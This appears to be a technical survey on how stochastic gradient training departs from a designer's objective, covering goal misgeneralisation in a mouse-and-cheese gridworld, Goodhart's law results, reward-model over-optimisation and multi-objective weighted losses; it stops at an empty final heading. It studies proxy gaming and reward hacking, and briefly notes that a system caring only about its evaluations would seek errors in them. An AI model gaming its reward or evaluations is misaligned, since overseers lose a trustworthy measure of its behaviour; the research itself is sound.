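# How well stochastic gradient training tracks a designer's objective in non-convex, multi-objective settings

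## The designer's objective, the training loss and the trained system's behaviour

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method for training neural networks, the functions behind most current AI systems. A designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example, and SGD changes the network's parameters in many small steps that tend to lower it. The loss is rarely what the designer cares about. A company that trains a driving system wants safe and comfortable journeys, but a computer cannot evaluate "safe and comfortable", so the company uses a loss instead. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the "true objective" and the "proxy" used in learning, which includes both the loss and the training data.

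Two complications make it hard to reason about the gap between the designer's objective and the trained system's behaviour. Designers usually want several things, so they combine several losses or rewards, which can pull the parameters in different directions. The loss of a neural network is also non-convex, which means, roughly, that very different parameter settings can all give a low loss. A low final loss therefore does not determine what kind of system training has produced.

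### Three objectives

The *intended objective* is what the designer wants the system to achieve on every input it will receive. It usually exists only in people's heads. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point to theorem proving as an exception, where the test can match what the designer wants because a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

The *training objective* is the loss to be minimised, or the reward to be maximised, that training actually computes. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ for the loss on one example and $D$ for the distribution that supplies the examples. The training objective is then the average

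$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell(f_\theta, x)].$$

Both $\ell$ and $D$ can depart from the designer's intention. A designer who wants few wrong classifications often trains on the hinge loss because it gives gradient descent a slope to follow and a count of errors does not. Data can cause a problem even with a suitable loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua imagine a cow detector trained on photographs of cows in grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) includes a further ingredient, regularisation terms, which are separately weighted penalties that favour simpler or more robust solutions. With these terms, even training on a single task is a small compromise between aims.

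The *effective objective* best describes what the trained system does, including on new inputs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call it the behavioural objective. They define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, where inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Researchers at DeepMind, in a scheme that Analytics India Magazine summarised, use the terms ideal, design and revealed specifications, which roughly correspond to the designer's objective, the training loss and the effective objective.

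An observer infers the effective objective from behaviour, so nothing inside the network has to correspond to it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle as its designer intended but contains no goal and runs no search. They also note that, under the definition, any object has a behavioural objective if "do exactly what this object does" counts as one. Such an objective fits the object's behaviour perfectly but is no help in predicting it.

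Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the bottle-cap problem by comparing two explanations of a recorded run. Under one, the system is an agent whose actions tend to maximise some reward $R$; under the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule. They speak of a goal only where the agent explanation makes the recorded behaviour more probable on average. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate rewards:

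$$P(R \mid \text{run}) \propto P(\text{run} \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The ranking depends on the prior $P(R)$, and more than one reward may fit. The movements of one of their game-playing agents suited both "move right" and "move towards a tall wall" until the authors ran further tests to separate the two. (They use "intended objective" for the reward that training computes, which does no harm in a game where the reward is just what the designers want, and causes confusion elsewhere.)

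Researchers disagree about how much an observer can infer about a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that gaps between an agent's internal model of the world and its real environment strictly limit what an observer can learn about its goals, and therefore also looks for goal-related representations inside the network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise works with "internally-represented goals", a stronger notion than a good description of behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), however, argues that neither behaviour nor internal states allow an objective measurement of goal-directedness. The effective objective is a more modest idea than the goal-directedness that paper criticises. It has to predict what the system will do on inputs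 the observer has not yet tried, and new inputs can show it to be wrong.

### The update rule and the loss landscape

SGD starts from some setting of the parameters, usually a random one, and repeats a single step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_{B_t}(\theta_t).$$

Here $B_t$ is a small random batch of training examples and $L_{B_t}$ is the average loss on that batch. The gradient $\nabla L_{B_t}$ gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the batch loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Subtracting the gradient, scaled by a small positive step size $\eta$, moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the batch loss. Over many random batches the gradient averages out to the gradient of the full training loss, although any single step may make the full loss worse. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that the same scheme covers the pre-training of language models,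 where the loss is the negative log-probability of the text, as well as fine-tuning on labelled answers and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

The intended objective does not appear in this rule, so it can influence the parameters only through the loss and the data. The rule is also local. Each step depends on the slopes at the current parameter setting and does not compare that setting with distant ones that might be better, or that might score equally well but behave differently.

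A network with two parameters is enough to show the vocabulary that researchers use for this process. Let it multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and suppose that it ought to return the input unchanged. On the input 1 the squared error is

$$L(a,b) = (ab - 1)^2.$$

At $a = 2$, $b = 1$, the loss is 1 and its slopes in $a$ and $b$ are 2 and 4. One step with $\eta = 0.1$ gives $a = 1.8$, $b = 0.6$, where the loss is 0.0064.

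The *loss landscape* is this loss plotted as a height above the $(a,b)$ plane. A *minimum* is a point with no lower point nearby, and it is global if no point anywhere is lower. Every point on the curve $ab = 1$ is a global minimum with loss zero, so the minima form two valley floors, one where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. At $(0,0)$ the loss is 1 and the slope is zero in every direction, but the point is a *saddle*, not a minimum. Like the ground at a mountain pass, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. It falls if $a$ and $b$ both increase or both decrease, and rises if one increases while the other decreases. A *basin* is a region from which descent leads to the same low-loss set. With very small steps, any start with $a + b > 0$ ends in the positive valley and any start with $a + b < 0$ ends in the negative one.

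A landscape is *convex* if the loss at any point on the straight line between two settings is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Every minimum of a convex landscape is global, so descent with suitable steps cannot end at a worse one. The toy landscape is not convex, since $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have loss zero but their midpoint has loss 1. The landscapes of full-sized networks are not convex either. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, gives a different point in parameter space but leaves the network's function unchanged. If the landscape were convex, the average over all such reorderings would have a loss no higher than the original's. But averaging makes all the units in the layer identical, and a layer of identical units can do little more than a single unit.

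All of the toy model's zero-loss settings compute the same function, so it makes no practical difference which one training finds. The choice can matter in a larger network, where two settings can agree on every training example but disagree on other inputs.

### The cheese-in-the-corner gridworld

Reinforcement learning replaces known right answers with rewards. An agent observes its situation, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward, over and over until the episode ends. Its *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the rule, here computed by a network, that gives the probability of each action $a$ in situation $s$. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, and $R(\theta)$ is the return that the policy earns on average. *Regret* is the shortfall from the best achievable average, $G(\theta) = R_{\max} - R(\theta)$,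 so minimising regret and maximising return are the same task. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, runs a batch of $B$ episodes and moves the parameters along

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t} r_{i,\ge t}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $r_{i,\ge t}$ is the discounted reward that episode $i$ brought from step $t$ onwards. An action becomes more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it.

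A small gridworld makes the three objectives easy to tell apart. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) place a mouse and a piece of cheese on a 13 by 13 grid whose outer ring is wall, leaving 11 by 11 open cells. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the mouse takes too long, the episode ends with no reward. A mouse that reaches the cheese after $T$ steps receives a return of $\gamma^{T-1}$, so when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, the best policy takes a shortest path. The network receives the whole grid as input, with separate markers for wall, mouse and cheese.

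The experimenters also set a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The cheese lies in a random open cell, with every cell equally likely, in a fraction $\alpha$ of training episodes, and in the top-left corner in the rest. The mouse always starts in a random cell other than the one with the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, in which the mouse had to find its way through a maze. Elliott and colleagues removed the maze, which made the environment small enough that they can compute any policy's regret exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

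Suppose the designer's intended objective is for the mouse to reach the cheese wherever it lies. The training objective is the average discounted reward under the chosen $\alpha$. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy*, a quantity or feature that correlates with the intended objective in training but can diverge from it later. When $\alpha$ is 0, a mouse that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner make equally good moves in every training episode, and both can reach zero regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such an episode "non-distinguishing", meaning that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Some episodes with the cheese elsewhere also fail to distinguish the two rules. For example, if the mouse and cheese are both in the top row, with the cheese to the mouse's left, the shortest path to the corner passes over the cheese.

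The cheese can be in any of 121 places and the mouse in any of the remaining 120, which gives 14,520 combinations. With $\alpha = 0$, training visits only the 120 in which the cheese is in the corner. Training never directly rewards behaviour in the other 14,400, so what the mouse does there depends on how the network generalises. An observer could not work out the effective objective from training episodes alone and would have to move the cheese to find out.

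The grid is also a clearer example than the bottle cap of an objective that the network does not store. The rule "move up unless a wall is directly above, otherwise move left" takes the mouse to the top-left corner by a shortest path from any cell. "Go to the corner" describes this behaviour perfectly, but the rule contains no representation of a corner and no comparison of routes.

### Four questions about a mismatch

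When the effective objective differs from the intended one, four questions help to find the cause.

The loss terms may not capture everything the designer wants. In the gridworld, a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese is right if that is all the designer wants. If the designer also wants the mouse to avoid certain cells, but no term covers them, even perfect training will not teach it to do so.

Reward terms that are sensible individually can lose the designer's intended balance when combined. For example, a designer might reward an agent for reaching cheese in a grid, then add a bonus for each newly visited cell to encourage exploration. Because reaching the cheese ends the episode, a large enough weight on the bonus means that touring the grid yields more reward than going straight to the cheese.

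Even if the training loss has the right terms and weights, training may not reach low loss. The parameters may settle, or stay for a long time, at values that produce a policy with substantial regret.

With $\alpha = 0$, the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker both satisfy the training objective perfectly, so the loss cannot determine which one training reaches. That depends on the *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes training favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well. If the trained system then acts competently on new inputs but towards the wrong end, this is *objective misgeneralisation*, usually called goal misgeneralisation in the literature. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the specification is correct.

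The questions distinguish between causes of failure, but a single failure can have several causes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise badly from it. Some failures can also be described in two ways. One can attribute the cow detector's failure to photographs that did not capture what the designer meant, or to a training process that led the detector to rely on grass when the animal's shape would have worked equally well.

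In a related analysis, statistical learning theory splits the excess loss of a trained model over the best possible one into approximation error (the network cannot express the best function), estimation error (the data are a finite and perhaps skewed sample) and optimisation error (training stopped short of the minimum). Maier and colleagues use this split against what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its objective. They argue that all three errors are present in practice, so the assumption is false. That is true in the strict sense that a single misclassified photograph refutes the assumption, but it gives little idea of how far a system will stray or in what direction. They also take each error to be at least zero, which is not always correct. Stopping early can leave a network with a higher training loss but a lower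 loss on new data, and the optimisation error, as they measure it, is then negative. The larger limitation here is that the split measures only amounts of loss, and a corner-seeking mouse trained at $\alpha = 0$ has no excess loss on the kind of episode it trained on.

### Outer and inner alignment

Much of the literature uses an older two-part division. Hubinger and colleagues called the match between the training loss and the programmers' intention *outer alignment*. They used *inner alignment* only for trained networks that are themselves optimisers, searching through options by some criterion, and defined it as the match between that criterion and the loss. Later writers often apply "inner" to any trained system whose behaviour departs from its loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses neither term. It distinguishes goal misspecification, where the given goal is an imperfect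 proxy, from goal misgeneralisation, where the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data.

In the looser usage, outer alignment covers what the loss terms mean and how the designer weights them, and inner alignment covers which solution training reaches. There is no agreed category for failures of the optimisation itself. *A misalignment taxonomy* lists "gradient misalignment" separately, for failures caused by a biased gradient.

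Even in the gridworld, the two-way split can label the same failure inner or outer. A mouse trained with $\alpha = 0$ goes to the corner when the cheese is moved. This failure is inner if the reward was "1 for reaching the cheese", because the loss was then right, and outer if the reward was "1 for reaching the top-left cell", because the loss was then wrong. But the two rewards gave identical values in every training episode, so they produced identical gradients and the same network. The label depends on the rewards the mouse would have received in situations that never arose in training, and those hypothetical rewards had no effect on the parameters. Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, avoids this difficulty by asking whether incorrect rewards during training or inductive biases mainly caused the misbehaviour. By that criterion, the mouse's failure is clearly due to inductive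 bias, whichever reward the designer wrote down.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner objects to using the split as a guide to building systems. The split suggests a plan in which we write a loss that captures what we want very closely, then train a system to care only about optimising that loss. Paul Christiano, whom Turner quotes, also treats inner and outer alignment as steps in a plan, and doubts that anyone can sort the parts of a finished system under the two terms. Turner thinks the plan makes the problem harder than it is. He compares a loss to a chisel, which shapes the circuits in a network but need not resemble the result. When a designer rewards an agent for putting away trash, the update strengthens the computations that led to that action rather than installing "maximise reward" as a goal. He adds that a system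 that cared only about its evaluations would have reason to look for errors in them, so a perfect match with the loss may not be desirable.

The update rule supports the descriptive half of this claim. The REINFORCE formula multiplies changes to action probabilities by the reward, but it does not write the reward function into the network. The practical half is harder to establish. A reward that follows the wrong actions strengthens the wrong computations, so errors in the loss still matter whatever behaviour training produces. A designer who wants to use the loss to shape the network's computations also has to know which ones a given reward will strengthen when several would have earned it. In the gridworld with $\alpha = 0$, the designer would have to know in advance whether the reward will produce a mouse that follows the cheese or one that goes to the corner.

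## Losses that leave out part of what the designer wants

Designers leave things out of a loss because they cannot easily measure them, cannot define them, or do not think of them until a trained system has neglected them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts between people, which are also incomplete. It treats the gaps as a fundamental problem that good engineering alone will not remove.

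Early in training, lowering a loss that omits part of what the designer wants often still helps the designer. It no longer reliably helps once the loss can be lowered further only by making something it omits worse.

### A budget with one half unrewarded

Suppose a designer has a budget of 10 to split between $x$ and $y$, and values the result at $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. The training objective rewards $\sqrt{x}$ alone.

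| $x$ | $y$ | Proxy, $\sqrt{x}$ | True value, $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving budget from $y$ to $x$ always raises the proxy, but it changes the true value at a rate of $1/(2\sqrt{x}) - 1/(2\sqrt{y})$ per unit moved, which is positive only while $x$ is smaller than $y$. Past the even split, the designer loses more on $y$ than they gain on $x$, and by the time the proxy reaches its maximum, the true value is lower than it was at the start. If training had started at (8, 2), it would have lowered the true value from the first step.

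### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and the designer's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for a shared budget. Each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. All three functions are continuous. The optimiser moves continuously through feasible states and pushes the proxy towards its highest feasible value.

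If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed budget to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher proxy score. The floor may still be tolerable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns how low the designer's utility can fall when a proxy is optimised. Its condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. They show that the condition holds if and only if, for every $u$, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that full optimisation of the proxy drives the designer's utility to $u$ or below.

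Compactness leads to harm because a compact set of acceptable states contains one with the highest proxy score, and from that state the optimiser can still lower the omitted attribute a little and raise a rewarded one. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any acceptable state, so an optimiser that keeps approaching the maximum must eventually leave the acceptable set. This proof does not depend on the optimisation algorithm or on which attributes the designer chose to reward.

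The result depends on both compactness and the low floor. If the designer in the budget example valued $x + y$ instead, shifting the budget to $x$ would do no harm, because more $x$ would always make up for less $y$. The set of acceptable states would then be unbounded. The floor determines the size of the loss. With square roots and a floor of zero, the value falls no lower than 3.16. If the designer instead values the split at $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, which is defined for negative amounts too, the floor for $y$ can be below zero. Fully optimising $x$ then gives a value of about −1 if the floor is 0, −148 if it is −5, and −22,000 if it is −10.

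Much therefore depends on what a loss omits. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, the designer of a content recommender values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100. The best split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximising the sum of any two gives about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. This drop is substantial but not unlimited. The theorem describes the limit of complete optimisation, and does not establish how soon the harm begins or whether a real training run would get that far. It also does not cover a loss that contains every term but weights them badly.

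### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the budget example, diminishing returns caused the decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how such a decline can happen in reinforcement learning without diminishing returns.

They describe a policy $\pi$ by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted number of times that it is expected to take each action in each state:

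$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

A policy's expected return under a reward $R$ is the sum of $\eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so it is linear in the occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Training towards a reward amounts to climbing in a fixed direction inside this solid until reaching a face, and then sliding along that face.

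Suppose the polytope is a triangle in which $x$ and $y$ are at least 0 and add up to at most 10. Let the true reward be $x + 2y$ and the proxy be $x$. Starting from (2, 2), the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase $x$ alone, which leads to the edge of the triangle at (8, 2) and doubles the true reward from 6 to 12. The proxy can then rise further only by moving along the edge to (10, 0), which reduces $y$ and lowers the true reward to 10. The directions of the two rewards are about 63° apart, which is close enough for them to rise together in the interior but not along the edge. If the angle were less than 45°, the true reward would keep rising all the way to (10, 0).

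The same picture gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the true and proxy rewards is at most $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert,$$

where $J$ is the proxy return and $R$ is the proxy reward, projected onto the directions in which the polytope extends. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved. In the triangle, it is 1 on the way to the edge and 0.71 along it. With $\theta$ at 63° the threshold is 0.89, so the rule stops at (8, 2), which is the best point on the path. If each step brings a smaller gain per unit of distance than the last, as in steepest ascent, this stopping point is also the best one for the worst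 true reward within the angle.

Planning for the worst case can mean missing an improvement. The reward $x - 2y$ is also 63° from the proxy, and under it the slide along the edge would have raised the designer's value from 4 to 10. The rule still stops at (8, 2) because it cannot distinguish the two cases.

The experiments testing this used small gridworlds, cliff walks, trees and randomly generated environments. Blending pairs of random reward functions produced proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy became stronger. The effect therefore does not require a contrived example, but 19.3% is not an estimate of how often it happens with rewards that people write. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the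 environment.

### Reward over-optimisation in language models

Language models provide more realistic measurements. Developers often use a *reward model* as a proxy for human judgement. They train this network to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model against its scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human labellers and called its score the gold reward. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of pairs of answers.

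They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters. To measure how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial policy $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the answers $y$ that $\pi$ produces. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold reward followed

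$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The authors chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

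Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn from that data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would raise the gold reward by half as much as the proxy score, and would never lower it.

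*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports this pattern for methods that train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the amount of preference data affects the peak. It used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 candidate answers to each. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with $M$ comparisons was close to linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$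 of 0.992. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, at 0.803. The returns to data are very small, since the 500-fold increase in $M$ raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. A line in $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies.

Their theory treats optimisation as choosing the best of many random draws. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ beats the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, of which only a fraction $p$ are relevant to a given prompt. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the choice further, to roughly the best of $e^K$ answers. The possible gain is therefore at most

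$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy can bring no more true reward, however well someone has trained the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to locate each peak, which a developer with only a proxy could not do. They did not test human preferences or train a policy by reinforcement learning. Neither study examines whether the labels differ from what people want, or whether reward hacking spreads to a model's other behaviour.

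### Stopping early, KL penalties and renewed feedback

Instead of optimising a proxy to the end, designers can stop early, penalise distance from a trusted model, or keep correcting the proxy. Each method can limit the damage, but each needs information that the proxy does not supply.

To stop training at the right time, the designer needs either occasional measurements of the true objective or a bound on how far the proxy departs from it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle between the two from how the reward was learned, or from expensive expert judgements. If the real angle is larger than the bound, their rule can, in the worst case, allow as much harm as unrestricted training. A designer who has forgotten $y$ has no reason to suspect the bound is wrong.

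A KL penalty is an extra loss term that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. The designer still has to choose the penalty's strength. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting the KL limit grow with $\log(pM)$, but a developer would have to estimate $p$. A limit that suits one method may not suit another, since reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially within a small KL limit.

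Collecting new feedback addresses the problem more directly, because the new labels cover answers that the current policy gives. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. At the distance where the gold reward from a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds and that distances add up, and it must fail if the rounds become too short.

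Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out what a person needs to know to give such feedback well. If the optimiser might reduce an omitted attribute by any amount for a tiny gain on the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so lets it increase rewarded ones. The designer should then reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the gain in utility per unit of budget, and update the choice as the state changes. In the budget example, that means rewarding $x$ at (2, 8), stopping at (5, 5), and rewarding $y$ at (8, 2). Utility is then sure to rise as long as each round stays close to its starting state. But the designer must know every attribute that matters and how much each currently matters, and must react before the optimiser has moved far.

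### When the preference is in the loss

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that adding a missing preference to the loss can serve that preference worse than leaving it out of training and applying it afterwards.

Their main example is the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays, where missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm. A common approach is to multiply the loss on pneumonia images by a large weight, here 99. The alternative is to train without weights, so that the network learns to estimate the plain probability $q$ of pneumonia, and then to correct its output. With two classes, the correction is

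$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}.$$

This prediction also minimises the weighted loss for a network given $q$, so the two procedures should agree if training works equally well for both.

An image classifier was trained five times with each method on data from 91,324 X-rays, then scored on the weighted loss using images kept out of training. The loss averaged 0.805 for the networks trained on it and 0.749, about 7% lower, for those given the later correction. The worst corrected run beat the best weighted one. The correction also improved a score based on the final diagnoses, from 0.292 to 0.309. The advantage varied by condition, with the loss 6% lower for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but only 1.4% lower for infiltration, where the diagnosis score did not change. In a test on everyday photographs with extra weight on cats, the correction lowered the loss by 27% but raised the classification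 score only from 0.988 to 0.989. In the pneumonia test, unweighted training without the correction, which left out the preference altogether, did worse than weighted training.

Autor and colleagues argue that heavy weights reduce the benefit of learning to tell cases apart. Under the weighted loss, the best prediction is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. This explanation is less certain than the measurements. They acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and most X-rays probably have a near-zero chance of pneumonia in a dataset where only 0.3% show it. Weighting may also just make training noisier, since that 0.3% of the images then carries nearly a quarter of the total weight.

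The correction works because a classifier outputs probabilities that a designer can reweight after training. The study does not cover systems that act over many steps, where a policy's action probabilities already reflect the trade-offs in its training reward.

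## Weighted sums of losses and the trade-offs they cannot reach

Designers who want several things usually write a loss for each, multiply each loss by a fixed weight and train on the total. For losses $L_1, \dots, L_k$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the training objective is

$$L_w(\theta) = w_1 L_1(\theta) + \dots + w_k L_k(\theta).$$

This *weighted sum*, or linear scalarization, is convenient because SGD can treat the total like any other loss. In convex problems, adjusting the weights can produce any achievable compromise between the losses, but in non-convex problems, some good compromises do not minimise the weighted sum for any choice of weights, so even perfect training would not find them.

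### Pareto optima and the shape of the front

A parameter setting is a *Pareto optimum* if no other setting is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of loss values of the Pareto optima. Suppose a designer can choose among three models, with losses (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). All three are Pareto optima, since switching from any one to another improves one loss and worsens the other.

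With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the three weighted sums are $1-w$, $w$ and 0.6. The smaller of $w$ and $1-w$ is never more than 0.5, so the balanced model never has the lowest sum. If its losses were (0.4, 0.4) instead, it would have the lowest sum for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

A plot with one loss on each axis shows why. Models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Minimising the sum slides this line towards the lower left until it is about to leave the set of achievable points. The last points it touches are on the lower-left part of the set's convex envelope, the outline a string would follow if pulled tight around the set. The point (0.6, 0.6) is above the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so the sliding line always passes it before reaching at least one of the other two points.

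Minimising a sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto optimum, because a setting that was better on one loss and no worse on the others would have a lower sum. The converse, that every Pareto optimum minimises some weighted sum, needs convexity. If every loss is convex, the setting halfway between two others does at least as well as their average on each loss. The front therefore cannot have a dent like the one at (0.6, 0.6), and every point on it lies on a straight line that does not cut into the achievable set. The slope of that line gives the weights that select the point, although at the ends of the front one weight may have to be zero. Mahapatra and Rajan (2021) point out in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* that it is also enough for the set of achievable losses to be convex. Neural networks guarantee neither condition. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, Lin,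 Zhen and colleagues (2019) tried 100 random weightings on a synthetic problem whose front bulged away from the origin, and could not cover the front.

Other ways of combining losses avoid this restriction. Chebyshev scalarization minimises the largest weighted shortfall, $\max_i w_i(L_i - z_i)$, where $z_i$ is the best achievable value of loss $i$. In the three-model example with equal weights, the balanced model scores 0.3 and the others 0.5, so the method selects the balanced model. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) contrasts the two methods on this point. The Chebyshev formula depends on the reference values $z_i$, whereas adding a constant to a loss does not change which model minimises a weighted sum. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) therefore combines excess losses, measured from the best possible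 value for each task, so that a task with high unavoidable error does not distort the comparison.

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find the solution. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested the linear sum and the Chebyshev formula in reinforcement learning on a concave version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine can collect a small treasure quickly or a larger one slowly. Eleven weightings of the linear sum failed to recover the Pareto front, and the Chebyshev formula also left large gaps in it. A third method, which learns a set of trade-offs instead of a single score, found all but one of the solutions.

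### The cosine example

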